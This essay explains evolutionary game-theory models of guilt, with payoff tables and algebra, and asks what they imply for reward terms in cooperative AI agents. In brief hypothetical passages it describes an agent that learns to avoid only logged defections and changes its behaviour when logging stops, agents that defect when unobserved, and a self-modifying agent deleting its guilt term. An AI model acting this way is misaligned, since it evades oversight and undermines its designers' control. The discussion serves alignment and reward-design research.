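# What evolutionary models of guilt can and cannot teach designers of cooperative AI agents

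## Guilt as a strategy in a repeated game

Guilt is the unpleasant feeling of having done wrong, usually to somebody else. People who feel it apologise, make repairs, punish themselves or accept punishment from others, and people who expect to feel it often avoid doing wrong. Since the 1970s, biologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain why humans have this emotion despite its disadvantages. Much of that work uses evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread or die out in a population whose members affect one another's success.

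Some researchers want to put guilt into machines. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) modelled guilt as a penalty that an agent imposes on itself after acting selfishly. They offered the results as guidance for designers of multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs or robots that interact. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) went further and suggested that building ethical machines may involve giving them an emotional capacity to judge their own actions and repent. Whether this is good advice depends on what the penalty does in the models, which takes a little game theory to explain.

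### The donation game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of a temptation to act selfishly. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff R (for reward); if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

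The donation game is the simplest version. To cooperate is to pay a cost c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b. To defect is to do nothing. That gives T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 2 and c = 1, the row player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

In either column, defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, because the defector avoids the cost of cooperating. Game theorists call this property "equal gains from switching", a term that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) applies to the donation game. The property makes the game convenient because a single number measures the temptation to defect. If both players defect, each gets 0, but each would get 1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only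 pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

Repeating the game can make cooperation score higher than defection. Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds, and one plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. A partner who always defects gets 2 in the first round and 0 after that, while a partner who always cooperates gets 10 in total. The partner still has an incentive to defect at the end, since defecting only in the last round gives 11. Modellers of the repeated game usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which holds here since 2 > 1. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily.

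So reciprocity can make cooperation advantageous without any emotion. Researchers have long argued about how reliably it does so, and the newest results are favourable. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members remember only the previous round. With 100 players and rare mutation, payoffs stayed low in many donation games. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of one in a hundred, the population reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. Anyone who claims that guilt produces cooperation in a repeated game therefore has to show that it does better than reciprocity alone.

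### How a strategy spreads

In an evolutionary model nobody has to reason about the game. Each agent carries a strategy, which is a fixed rule for playing. Agents play, collect a score and now and then compare themselves with somebody else. The score that counts in this comparison is the agent's fitness. Pereira and colleagues, like Nowak, use a rule known as pairwise comparison. Agent A looks at agent B and takes over B's strategy with probability

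p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the two fitnesses and β sets how much the difference matters. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. At β = 1, an agent copies somebody who scores 1 point higher about 73% of the time, and somebody who scores 1 point lower about 27% of the time. For large β the better scorer nearly always wins. Modellers also let agents switch to a random strategy occasionally, since copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has disappeared. The copying can stand for people imitating the successful or for genes passing to offspring; the arithmetic is much the same.

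Suppose everyone in a large population plays the donation game once with everyone else, and a share x of them cooperate. A cooperator scores 2x − 1 on average and a defector scores 2x, so defectors always score 1 more. Because players copy those who score better, cooperators turn into defectors faster than defectors turn into cooperators, until almost no one cooperates. The population's average score is x, so it falls from 1 towards 0 as cooperation declines.

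Guilt seems even less likely to evolve than cooperation. If two agents always defect, but one also loses 0.5 points per encounter by punishing itself, they treat others identically, but the guilty one scores lower, so others copy it less. O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that fear has an obvious use because it keeps an animal away from danger, whereas guilt leads people to do things that seem plainly bad for them, such as paying reparations and seeking out punishment. For guilt to spread, it must bring some benefit that makes up for these losses.

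O'Connor also points out that selection acts on behaviour, so a state of mind affects fitness only through the behaviour it causes. One of these models may show that altruistic behaviour increases fitness under certain conditions, but anything that produces the behaviour would then have the same benefit. Concluding that guilt in particular evolved for this reason requires separate evidence that guilt produces the behaviour in humans.

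### The hypothesis of Trivers and Frank

The best-known proposal for how guilt benefits the people who feel it comes from Trivers (1971), who speculated in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* that guilt evolved because it makes defection less attractive. A cheat may gain materially but also suffers, and the prospect of suffering keeps people cooperating. O'Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, gives the example of a hunter who shares meat because he would feel guilty about keeping it all. This guilt benefits the hunter if the group returns favours and punishes the stingy, because he then gets back more than the meat was worth.

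The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that guilt helps even a hunter who can calculate the advantage of sharing, because people overweight immediate rewards. The stolen meat is here now and the lost friendship is months away, so an immediate pang of guilt corrects a bias that calculation leaves in place. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a review of the book, describes a further argument that guilt works as a commitment device. Someone whose conscience will stop them cheating, even when they would gain by it, makes a better partner than someone who recalculates each time. If others can recognise this conscience, they will choose that person for profitable dealings.

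That last step depends entirely on whether others can recognize guilt, and the evidence casts doubt on this. Collins objects that some people, including psychopaths, fake emotions well. O'Connor adds that guilt, unlike anger or fear, has no characteristic facial expression or posture, which is odd for something that evolved as a signal.

O'Connor's preferred solution is to make apologies too costly for cheats. Suppose a player who has defected must pay 5 before the partner will cooperate again. A player who means to cooperate for ten more rounds stands to gain 10 and should pay. A cheat who means to defect at once stands to gain only 2 and should not. On this account, the cost that made guilt puzzling makes the apology believable. But O'Connor and Sarita Rosenstock found in their models that high costs still lower the fitness of those who pay them, which makes guilt less likely to evolve.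 The necessary cost falls if others can detect guilt even slightly.

None of this shows that human guilt arose in any of these ways. Pereira and colleagues note that cultural pressure could have produced it as easily as biological evolution, and O'Connor thinks both probably contributed. The mechanism matters more to a designer than the history, and the phrase "less attractive" is ambiguous about the mechanism.

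### Payoff, fitness, reward and objective

Whether guilt makes defection less attractive depends on who is judging and by what measure. Suppose a software agent plays one round of the donation game and defects on a partner who cooperates. Its *material payoff*, what it gains or loses in the game itself, is 2. It would have got 1 by cooperating. Suppose also that defecting carries a guilt cost, written γ in the models, of 1.5.

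In an evolutionary model, guilt subtracts a penalty from the agent's *fitness*, which drops to 0.5. The agent need not consider this number. If its strategy is to defect, take the penalty and defect again, it will keep doing so. The penalty affects the population, because others copy this agent less often than they would copy a defector that feels no guilt.

The designer of a learning agent, by contrast, gives it a *reward*, a number that training pushes it to increase, and can subtract 1.5 from that number after each defection. Defecting on a cooperator then earns a reward of 0.5, while cooperating with one earns 1. Over many rounds of training, the agent shifts towards cooperating, although its material payoff from defecting is still 2.

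The *objective* is the function an agent uses to rank outcomes when it chooses, and it can differ from the reward. Suppose that during training a log recorded every defection and triggered the deduction. One agent might learn to rank all defections low, while another might learn to rank only *logged* defections low. Both would have received the same reward throughout training, but they would behave differently once the log was switched off.

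Read as a claim about deterrence, Trivers's hypothesis concerns the agent's objective. In the running example, an agent that subtracts γ from the value it places on defecting will always cooperate if γ is above 1. Against a cooperator, it compares 2 − γ for defecting with 1 for cooperating, and against a defector, it compares −γ with −1. But if the subtraction affects only how the agent ranks outcomes, it deters defection without helping the agent spread, because the agent's fitness is still its material payoff, the same as any other unconditional cooperator's. In the one-shot population above, the agent would score 1 point less than the defectors around it and vanish as fast as other unconditional cooperators.

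Pereira and colleagues subtract γ from fitness, and contrast this with earlier work by Gaudou and colleagues, who put an aversion to guilt into the player's utility function (the economist's term for an objective). The two modelling choices answer different questions. A result about which strategies get copied does not directly show what an agent will learn from a reward term, or what it will want once it has learned, so a designer who uses such a result to design a reward term needs to justify the inference.

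### Guilt terms, penalties and sanctions

A *guilt term* is any part of an artificial agent's reward or objective that reduces the total after the agent has wronged another. A *penalty* is a deduction for a specified act that the designer writes directly into the reward. A *sanction* is a loss that other agents or an institution impose on the offender.

Guilt terms and penalties overlap. The deduction of 1.5 per defection in the example is a penalty, and it is also a guilt term because defecting on a cooperator wrongs the cooperator. A deduction for using too much memory would be only a penalty. Sanctions are easier to distinguish from guilt because they change the material payoff and, unlike guilt, require someone else to detect the offence and choose to punish it.

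Economists have made a similar distinction for people. Kaplow and Shavell (2007) treat guilt and virtue as incentives that a society can use resources to instil, and compare them with Pigouvian taxes, which charge people for the harm they do to others. In their analysis, guilt is best used where it can deter most of the harmful acts, while virtue is best where only a few people can be induced to behave well. A designer of AI agents could reasonably treat guilt the same way, as one of several instruments, and consider the resources needed to instil it.

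If a self-imposed deduction of 1.5 from an agent's payoff and a penalty of 1.5 lead to the same behaviour, the designer should pick whichever is easier to specify and check. A guilt term is worth adding only if it does something a penalty does not, perhaps responding to what the partner did, prompting repair, or giving other agents a reason for trust.

Guilt might not last in an artificial agent. Humans cannot simply switch guilt off, but an agent capable of self-modification (changing its own objective, reward or code) might be able to. It may also have a reason to, since the whole function of a guilt term is to make the agent worse off by its own measure. Whether it would delete the term depends on which measure it uses when it decides what to delete. Frank (1987) raised an earlier version of this question, about people, in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*.

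A cost in a model may not be guilt at all. Pereira and colleagues openly treat emotions as abstract strategies, without a body or feelings. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a similar model, but in their survey of the psychology, they describe guilt as including the thought that one has transgressed and an urge to put things right, neither of which is present in a number subtracted from a score. In a 2009 design for battlefield robots, Ronald Arkin and a co-author used the word for a value that rises after each wrongful lethal act and, instead of acting as a cost, prevents the robot from firing once it passes a threshold.

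## What the evolutionary models assume and find

Most of the evidence that guilt can spread among self-interested agents comes from three published models. In all three, agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and guilt or its expression lowers an agent's fitness. The models differ in what triggers this loss and what the agent gains in return.

### A counter, a threshold and a cost

In the 2017 model of Pereira and colleagues, every agent has a fixed threshold G and a guilt level g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 each time the agent does something it counts as wrong. Once g reaches G, the agent can apologise or punish itself, which lowers g by 1 and incurs the guilt cost γ. An apology gives the partner nothing except the knowledge that the agent has incurred this cost.

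Most of the results concern two extreme thresholds. An agent with an infinite G never pays, while an agent with G = 0 pays after every defection. This gives five strategies, and the letters in their names follow the order of events:

- C always cooperates and has no guilt.
- D always defects and has no guilt.
- CGC always cooperates, and would pay γ if it ever defected.
- DGD defects, pays γ, and goes on defecting and paying.
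- DGC defects in the first round, pays γ, and then cooperates.

CGC never defects, so it never incurs the guilt penalty and scores exactly the same as C. This fits poorly with Trivers's hypothesis that guilt works by making people unwilling to defect, because guilt has worked perfectly in CGC, yet the model gives it no advantage over an agent without guilt. The interesting results all concern DGC, which defects first and then reforms.

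### Why non-social guilt loses

Suppose first that guilt is non-social, so an agent with G = 0 loses γ after any defection, whatever its partner does. The table gives the row player's average fitness per round in the running example (b = 2, c = 1) for ten-round matches. It omits CGC because its row and column would be the same as C's.

| Non-social guilt | vs C | vs D | vs DGD | vs DGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
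| **C** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| **DGD** | 2 − γ | −γ | −γ | 1.8 − γ |
| **DGC** | 1.1 − 0.1γ | −0.9 − 0.1γ | −0.9 − 0.1γ | 0.9 − 0.1γ |

In the bottom right cell, two DGC agents both defect in the first round and get 0. Each then loses γ once and gets 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds, for an average of (9 − γ)/10. A plain defector who meets a DGC agent gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for an average of 1.8.

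D beats DGC by 0.9 + 0.1γ in every column. Most of that gap comes from DGC's cooperation rather than its guilt. A DGC agent cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, whoever its partner is, and loses 1 unit of payoff each time, so it is effectively an unconditional cooperator that starts one round late. With γ at zero, D would still beat it by 0.9. DGD behaves exactly like D but loses γ every round. When Pereira and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents under this rule, plain defectors took over at every value of γ.

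### Social guilt and the range of γ

When guilt is social, an agent that has defected incurs the penalty γ only if its partner cooperated or also incurs a penalty for its own defections. Pereira and colleagues defend this rule by common sense, arguing that it is odd to feel guilty about harming somebody who is trying to harm you, as in war. A DGC agent that meets a defector that feels no guilt therefore incurs no penalty and never switches to cooperation.

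| Social guilt | vs C | vs D | vs DGD | vs DGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DGD** | 2 − γ | 0 | −γ | 1.8 − γ |
| **DGC** | 1.1 − 0.1γ | 0 | −0.9 − 0.1γ | 0.9 − 0.1γ |

Only three cells differ from the earlier table. D now gets 0 against DGC instead of 1.8, and both guilt-prone defectors get 0 against D instead of losing points.

To work out which strategy wins, the model assumes that mutation is very rare. The population then nearly always consists of a single strategy. Now and again one mutant appears, and its strategy either dies out or spreads to everybody before the next mutant arrives. Strategy A is *risk-dominant* over strategy B if a lone A mutant is more likely to take over a population of B than a lone B mutant is to take over a population of A. Writing π(A, B) for what A scores against B, the condition in a large population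 is

π(A, A) + π(A, B) > π(B, A) + π(B, B).

In other words, A has to outscore B when the population is split evenly between them.

Take DGC against D, with Ω standing for the number of rounds. Two DGC agents average [(Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ]/Ω, and the other three payoffs are all 0. The condition is therefore

γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

The right-hand side is what two agents gain from cooperating in every round after the first. A DGC agent loses γ once to start this cooperation, so the gain has to be greater than γ.

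DGC against DGD takes a little more algebra. DGC scores [(Ω − 1)(b − c) − γ]/Ω against itself and [−(Ω − 1)c − γ]/Ω against DGD. DGD scores (Ω − 1)b/Ω − γ against DGC and −γ against itself. Multiplying everything by Ω turns the condition into

(Ω − 1)(b − 2c) − 2γ > (Ω − 1)b − 2Ωγ,

which simplifies to γ > c. After the first round, a DGD agent saves c per round by defecting and pays γ per round for having done so. If γ is smaller than c, showing guilt and carrying on as before is a profitable way to exploit agents who trust the display.

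Putting the two conditions together gives

c < γ < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

In the running example, this range is 1 < γ < 9. From the algebra alone, one would conclude that guilt is viable at almost any reasonable cost.

In the simulations, DGC was the most common strategy over a much narrower range of γ than the derived one. With b = 2 and c = 1, that range was roughly 1.0 to 1.5. At γ = 1.1, the population spent about 67% of its time as DGC, 30% as D and 2% as each of the two kinds of cooperator. At γ = 10, it spent all of its time as D. With b = 4, the derived range is 1 to 27, but Pereira and colleagues report that DGC was the most common strategy only from roughly 1.0 to 5.0.

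The reason is that the inequality leaves out plain cooperators (C). When a DGC agent meets C or another DGC agent, it differs from C only in defecting in the first round. That defection raises its payoff by c, and the resulting guilt lowers it by γ. C therefore outscores DGC whenever γ exceeds c, which is true throughout the supposedly viable range. Plain cooperators spread through the DGC population, and plain defectors then exploit and replace the plain cooperators. At γ = 1.1 the cooperators spread slowly because C leads by only 0.01 per round, while at γ = 4 it leads by 0.3. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025), in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, identify the same route from guilt through plain cooperation to defection in their extended model.

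The designer of such a population therefore has little room in setting the cost. It must exceed c to keep out agents who incur it without reforming, but only very slightly, to keep out agents who have no need to incur it. In the 2017 simulations, the best value of γ rose with the number of rounds but stopped depending on b/c once that ratio reached about 1.5.

Pereira and colleagues also tried thresholds G above zero, at which an agent defects G + 1 times before guilt changes its behaviour. The upper limit on γ falls to (Ω − G − 1)(b − c), so with G = 3 the range in the running example shrinks to 1 < γ < 6. DGC still did well at moderate thresholds, but its members wasted more rounds on mutual defection before cooperating. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold where DGC was still near its highest frequency.

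### When paying attention has a price

Social guilt requires an agent to know whether its partner cooperated or repented. The 2017 model gives agents this knowledge at no cost, whereas Cimpeanu and colleagues add a social cost, γs, for watching the partner and signalling one's own guilt. They also include social and non-social versions of DGC and DGD in the same population, along with C and D.

The charge creates a new weakness. In a population where everybody repents after the first round, there is nobody to watch out for, so the non-social DGC agent saves γs and loses nothing. It therefore has the advantage over the social version whenever γs is above zero. But it cooperates with plain defectors too, and they exploit it. Once defectors have taken over, social guilt can come back, provided that

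γ + (Ω + 1)γs < (Ω − 1)(b − c).

The population can thus cycle from social guilt to non-social guilt to defection and back to social guilt. In the running example, the condition becomes γ + 11γs < 9, so at γ = 1.1 the social cost γs must be below about 0.72, nearly three quarters of the cost of cooperating. When everyone could meet everyone, social guilt did best with γ close to c and γs small, and non-social guilt never became established.

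The results change a good deal when agents have fixed neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each agent plays with its four nearest neighbours and copies only them. With b = 2 and a social cost (the cost of observing others) of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated for γ between about 1 and 8, compared with roughly 1.0 to 1.5 in the 2017 model with free observation. The range is wider because cooperators on a lattice cluster together and mostly meet each other, so defectors no longer take over the whole population when it drifts from guilt to plain cooperation. Some non-social guilt also survived at intermediate γ when the social cost was high enough.

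The same paper also used scale-free networks of 1,000 agents with four neighbours on average, in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. At b = 2, the outcomes resembled those on the lattice. At b = 4, agents cooperated more than on the lattice, and non-social guilt became common across the whole range of costs tested.

Part of this cooperation comes from who an agent's neighbours are rather than from guilt. On the lattice at b = 4, cooperators without guilt dominated over a wide range of both costs, and social guilt led only when γ was high. Researchers already knew that networks, especially hubs, can sustain cooperation among agents without emotions, even in one-shot dilemmas.

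### Guilty apology after a mistake

In the models described so far, every defection is part of the agent's strategy, and DGC agents defect at the start of every match. *When it's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) models something closer to an ordinary lapse, in which an agent that meant to cooperate defects by accident and seeks forgiveness.

Their game is the running example with 1 added to every payoff, so defecting still gains 1. After each round the match continues with probability n, so it lasts 1/(1 − n) rounds on average, or 20 when n = 0.95. In most of their calculations, each choice goes wrong with probability 0.01. Besides C and D, there are three strategies. A *grim trigger* cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the match. A *guilt-prone* player does the same, except that it apologises at a cost after its own defections and forgives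 anyone who apologises to it. A *faker* always defects and always apologises, and each fake apology succeeds with probability p.

In a match averaging 20 rounds, two grim triggers will both try to cooperate in only about 14.5 rounds, because one slip by either ends the cooperation for good. Two guilt-prone players recover from every slip. Each expects to slip only 0.2 times in 20 rounds, so even a fairly costly apology takes little from its total payoff, while a faker has to apologise nearly every round. The model thus quantifies the costly-apology argument that O'Connor favours.

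The cost needed to keep fakers out depends on how often their apologies work. If they always work, the payoff formulas of Rosenstock and O'Connor imply that a guilt-prone population can keep fakers out only when an apology costs more than 1, the gain from defecting. This matches the condition γ > c in the 2017 model. If even 5% of fake apologies fail, a cost of about 0.03 is enough in matches that average 20 rounds, because a guilt-prone player who detects one fake apology stops cooperating for good. Longer matches lower the necessary cost further.

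Keeping rivals out of a guilt-prone population is easier than creating one. A population of defectors is stable in this model at every setting, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of strategies. Rosenstock and O'Connor therefore ran 10,000 random starting mixtures of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers for each setting and counted how many ended up guilt-prone. When 95% of fakes succeeded, guilt evolved most often at an apology cost of 0.4, among the costs they tried. When 90% succeeded, the best cost was 0.2. When fakes succeeded less often than that, any cost made guilt less likely to evolve, because it hurt the guilt-prone players without doing much to separate them from fakers. Guilt was also more likely to evolve when apologising cost fakers more than it cost sincere apologisers.

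Adding grim triggers to the mixture helped guilt evolve when apologizing reduced an agent's payoff only slightly, because grim triggers punish defectors and agents that fake guilt. When apologizing reduced the payoff a lot, grim triggers prevailed instead. Rosenstock and O'Connor conclude that guilty apology is viable only if the reduction is small and agents have some ability to tell real guilt from fake.

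The guilt-prone strategy combines apologising with forgiving those who apologise, and the model does not explain how the two came to go together. The paper acknowledges this gap and compares the combination to a secret handshake, by which cooperators recognise one another. It also notes other remedies for accidental feuds, such as retaliating only after two defections or forgiving a defection at random now and then. It sets these aside because humans did evolve guilt, so an account of its evolution needs to show only that guilt could have been advantageous. That reasoning is fair for humans, but it does not carry over to a machine, whose designers have not yet chosen guilt and could still use the other solutions.

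### What the modellers built in

Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* compares the agents in the 2025 study to much simpler versions of characters in the video game The Sims. Simplicity is not a flaw in a model, but several of the simplifications favour guilt or assume it exists.

- Strategies are fixed. No agent works out for itself that a different way of playing would pay better.
- No agent edits its own γ. The modeller sets one value for all guilt-prone agents and keeps it there for the whole run. A mutant that paid half as much would outscore other DGC agents as long as they still accepted its guilt as real, but no such mutant ever appears.
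- Guilt is there from the start. In the network simulations each agent begins with one of six strategies chosen with equal probability, and four of the six are guilt-prone, so about two thirds of the first generation already have guilt. In the well-mixed populations, mutation produces complete guilt-prone strategies as readily as it produces plain defectors.
- Agents can see whether their partners have paid. The 2017 model makes this free and perfectly accurate, and the 2025 model makes it costly but still accurate. Only the 2018 model lets an agent fool its partner about its guilt, and even there sincere apologies never fail.
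- The 2017 and 2025 models contain no ordinary reciprocator. Neither tit-for-tat nor the grim trigger is among their strategies, so guilt competes only with agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect and other versions of guilt.

The missing reciprocators matter most, because they leave open whether the successful strategy owes its success to guilt.

### Social guilt is conditional cooperation

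In the table for social guilt, the DGC row shows that after the first round a DGC agent cooperates with C, DGD and other DGC agents, but keeps defecting against D and gets 0. DGC is therefore a rule of reciprocity with a guilt cost attached, since it cooperates only with partners who have cooperated or repented.

The two tables are close to a controlled experiment, since they use the same γ and differ only in whether guilt depends on the partner. At γ = 1.1, the population spends no time in DGC when guilt ignores the partner and about 67% of its time there when guilt depends on the partner. This is mainly because D's payoff against DGC drops from 1.8 to 0, as DGC agents no longer cooperate with unrepentant defectors. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe social guilt as "more akin to a norm" than to the purely internal suffering of non-social guilt.

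In the model, the guilt cost γ serves to make DGD unprofitable. At γ = 0.5, which is low enough for DGD to profit from exploiting reformed agents, DGC held the population only about 15% of the time. But DGD can exploit DGC only because DGC keeps cooperating with a partner that pays γ, even if that partner defects every round. A reciprocator that responded to its partner's actions would stop cooperating after one round. If DGD is removed from the set of strategies, γ no longer needs a minimum value. It then only reduces DGC's payoff, and DGC does best against D when γ is zero.

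In the running example, tit-for-tat is risk-dominant over D without any guilt cost. Over ten rounds, it averages 1 per round against itself and −0.1 against D, while D averages 0.2 against it and 0 against other defectors, and 1 − 0.1 is greater than 0.2 + 0. A population of tit-for-tat players earns 1 per round, while a population of DGC agents with γ = 1.1 earns 0.79.

Tit-for-tat might still not win if it were added. DGC starts by defecting, so a lone DGC mutant among defectors loses nothing, while a lone tit-for-tat player loses 0.1 per round. Among cooperators, C scores the same as tit-for-tat, so C can spread by drift and defectors can then invade. Pereira and colleagues also used 100 agents and very rare mutation, conditions in which reciprocity often did poorly in Nowak's simulations. The 2017 and 2025 results don't show how guilt would compare with reciprocity in conditions that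 suit reciprocity better.

The 2018 model comes closest to separating the two, since grim triggers and guilt-prone players both reciprocate and differ only in apologising and forgiving. The result depends on which strategy is already in the majority. A guilt-prone population can keep grim triggers out if matches are long enough, because its members recover from accidents. But in a population of grim triggers, who never accept an apology, a guilt-prone newcomer lowers its own payoff by apologising and gains nothing in return. Rosenstock and O'Connor found that guilt can invade such a population only if apologising does not reduce the apologiser's payoff.

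## Guilt compared with penalties and sanctions

An agent with a fixed objective responds to how large a deduction is and when it applies, not to what the designer calls it. For example, one agent playing a single round of the donation game might have a guilt term that subtracts 1.5 after it defects, and another might have a penalty of 1.5 for the same act. Both rank cooperating above defecting whatever the partner does, so they behave the same way.

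Economic theory treats human guilt similarly. Kaplow and Shavell (2007) assume in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior* that people commit an act when its benefit exceeds the guilt they would feel for acting plus the virtue they would feel for refraining. They say their analysis does not depend on how people conceive of these feelings. The source of a reward also matters little in reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to increase its reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no hard computational line separates intrinsic from extrinsic rewards.

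For a sanction to be equivalent to guilt, the agent's objective must also count material payoff, because a fine deters by lowering that payoff. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about blame, which works only if the offender cares about it. Sanctions also rely on other people to detect and punish the offence. Guilt seems not to, which is the usual reason for preferring it.

### Detecting defections

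A player in the one-shot donation game gains c by defecting, whatever the partner does. If every defection draws a fine f > c, cooperation becomes dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does. If the enforcer detects only a fraction q of defections, the average fine per defection is qf, and the condition becomes qf > c. With c = 1 and q = 0.25, the fine must exceed 4.

If the agent's guilt term fires after 90% of its defections, cooperation is dominant when 0.9γ > 1, so γ only has to exceed about 1.11. If the term also misfires after 10% of its cooperative acts, the agent loses an average of 0.1γ when it cooperates, and the condition becomes 0.8γ > 1, or γ > 1.25.

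A designer can write a large number into a program as easily as a small one, so the smaller guilt term is not an advantage in itself. A fine of 4.5 at 25% detection and a guilt term of 1.25 at 90% both deduct an average of 1.125 per defection. The fine's variance is 27 times as large, so a learner needs about 27 times as many defections to estimate the average deduction equally well. That is a good reason to want a better detector, but not to prefer guilt, because a penalty connected to the same detector would also fire 90% of the time.

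The fine does worse if the agent can tell when someone is watching. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) simulated this problem in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, where each agent's chance of being observed is drawn at random every round and the agent can take it into account when choosing. If such an agent played the donation game under a fine of 4, it would cooperate whenever its chance of being observed was above 0.25 and defect in the other quarter of rounds. A guilt term that responded to the agent's own knowledge of what it had done would leave no such gap, which is the best argument for an internal incentive over an external one.

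Odouard and colleagues tested whether an internal motive could fill the gap. Their agents played a public goods game, in which the whole group shares the benefit of each contribution. Half of all actions went unobserved. Some agents were "norm internalizers", which follow the majority of their group even against their own interest. Adding them raised cooperation substantially, although they averaged at most about a third of the population and had the greatest effect at around 10%. Most of the increase came from other agents, because internalizers helped cooperation spread when it was rare and last longer once it was common. But the model represents conformity rather than guilt, and an internalizer in a group of defectors learns to defect.

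It is also unclear where an artificial agent's 90% would come from. If the designer's code computes the reward during training, it has to detect a wrong before it can subtract anything. If the agent judges its own conduct, it has a reason to be lenient. Kaplow and Shavell argue that people have the same weakness and would talk themselves out of feeling guilt if it depended on a complex assessment of each situation. They conclude that moral rules work better when they are broad and largely automatic. For a machine, such a rule amounts to a penalty on a specified act.

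Agents can also reduce monitoring without any internal motive. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes reciprocators that check their partner every round until both have cooperated for long enough, then check only occasionally. These reciprocators can outcompete tit-for-tat when checking substantially lowers their payoff.

### Paying for enforcement

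Punishing people takes time and resources, so everyone would rather leave it to others. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes the resulting second-order free-rider problem. People who cooperate but don't punish do better than the punishers, so punishment dies out, and then cooperation does too. If guilt makes an agent punish itself, others don't have to.

Guilt has an advantage over sanctions because it doesn't require another agent to give anything up. Penalties share this advantage, since the training code simply subtracts them from the agent's reward. Anyone with enough access to an agent to install guilt could install a penalty instead. When agents belong to different owners, no single designer can install either one in all of them, so this is where sanctions are hardest to do without.

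The theory of internalised norms does not show that conscience replaces punishment, either. *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) simulates individuals who choose whether to join a collective effort and whether to punish those who don't. Each maximises a utility function that initially gives norms no weight, but the capacity to care about norms can evolve. This capacity evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour more, when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting only participation was not effective. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* reports a similar condition, that norms must encourage punishment enough relative to cooperation.

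So internalised norms help a good deal by making people willing to punish others, rather than themselves. Odouard and colleagues point out that Gavrilets and Richerson also assumed perfect punishment, in which no free rider could escape notice. In their own account, punishing defectors and following the majority are complementary. Punishers sacrifice a lot when defectors are common and little when they are rare, while people who follow the majority sacrifice little until the majority cooperates. A designer who took these results seriously would put at least as much effort into getting agents to enforce norms against each other as into getting them to feel guilty.

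### Depending on the partner

Social guilt did much better than non-social guilt in the evolutionary models because it depended on the partner. A penalty can also depend on the partner. The table shows the one-shot donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 under three versions of a 1.5 deduction. Each cell gives the agent's reward for cooperating, then for defecting.

| The agent loses 1.5 after defecting on | Partner cooperates | Partner defects and has no such deduction | Partner defects and has the same deduction |
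|---|---|---|---|
| **Anyone** | 1 / 0.5 | −1 / −1.5 | −1 / −1.5 |
| **A cooperator** | 1 / 0.5 | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| **A cooperator, or a defector with the same deduction** | 1 / 0.5 | −1 / 0 | −1 / −1.5 |

An agent under the top rule always cooperates, so any defector that faces no deduction can exploit it. The middle rule protects the agent from this, but two agents that expect each other to defect will both defect. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the expected deduction for defecting is pf, so cooperating is better only when pf > c. With f = 1.5, the agent must be more than two thirds sure that its partner will cooperate.

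The bottom rule is the 2017 model's social guilt rewritten as a penalty, and it is clearly the best of the three. Two agents that both have it will cooperate, because each does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Neither will cooperate with a defector that lacks it. The rule needs only a condition in the reward function, not a feeling, but the agent must also know whether its partner has the same penalty, which is much harder to arrange.

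Designers can make sanctions conditional as well. Han summarises models of a technology race in which developers choose between safe and risky work. Sanctioning all risky work reduced it both where it was harmful and where it would have benefited everyone. Sanctioning it only when developers had voluntarily promised to be safe greatly reduced harmful risk-taking and avoided this over-regulation.

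A program may be able to draw finer distinctions than human guilt can. Kaplow and Shavell assume that society has to instil the same level of guilt for every act in a category, such as lying. Imagine ten lies that each benefit the liar by 1, nine of which harm someone by 3 while the tenth harms nobody. Guilt of 1.5 deters all ten, which avoids a net loss of 18 but also gives up a harmless gain of 1. A penalty that exempted the tenth lie would avoid the same loss and preserve the gain, if the designer could specify the exemption reliably.

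Guilt can also depend on what the partner expected, as in the economic concept of guilt aversion. A penalty could depend on the same expectations. Estimating them is the difficult part in both cases, and a partner who knew they mattered might exaggerate them to get more. An explicit agreement reduces this difficulty by recording the expectations.

### Repairing the damage

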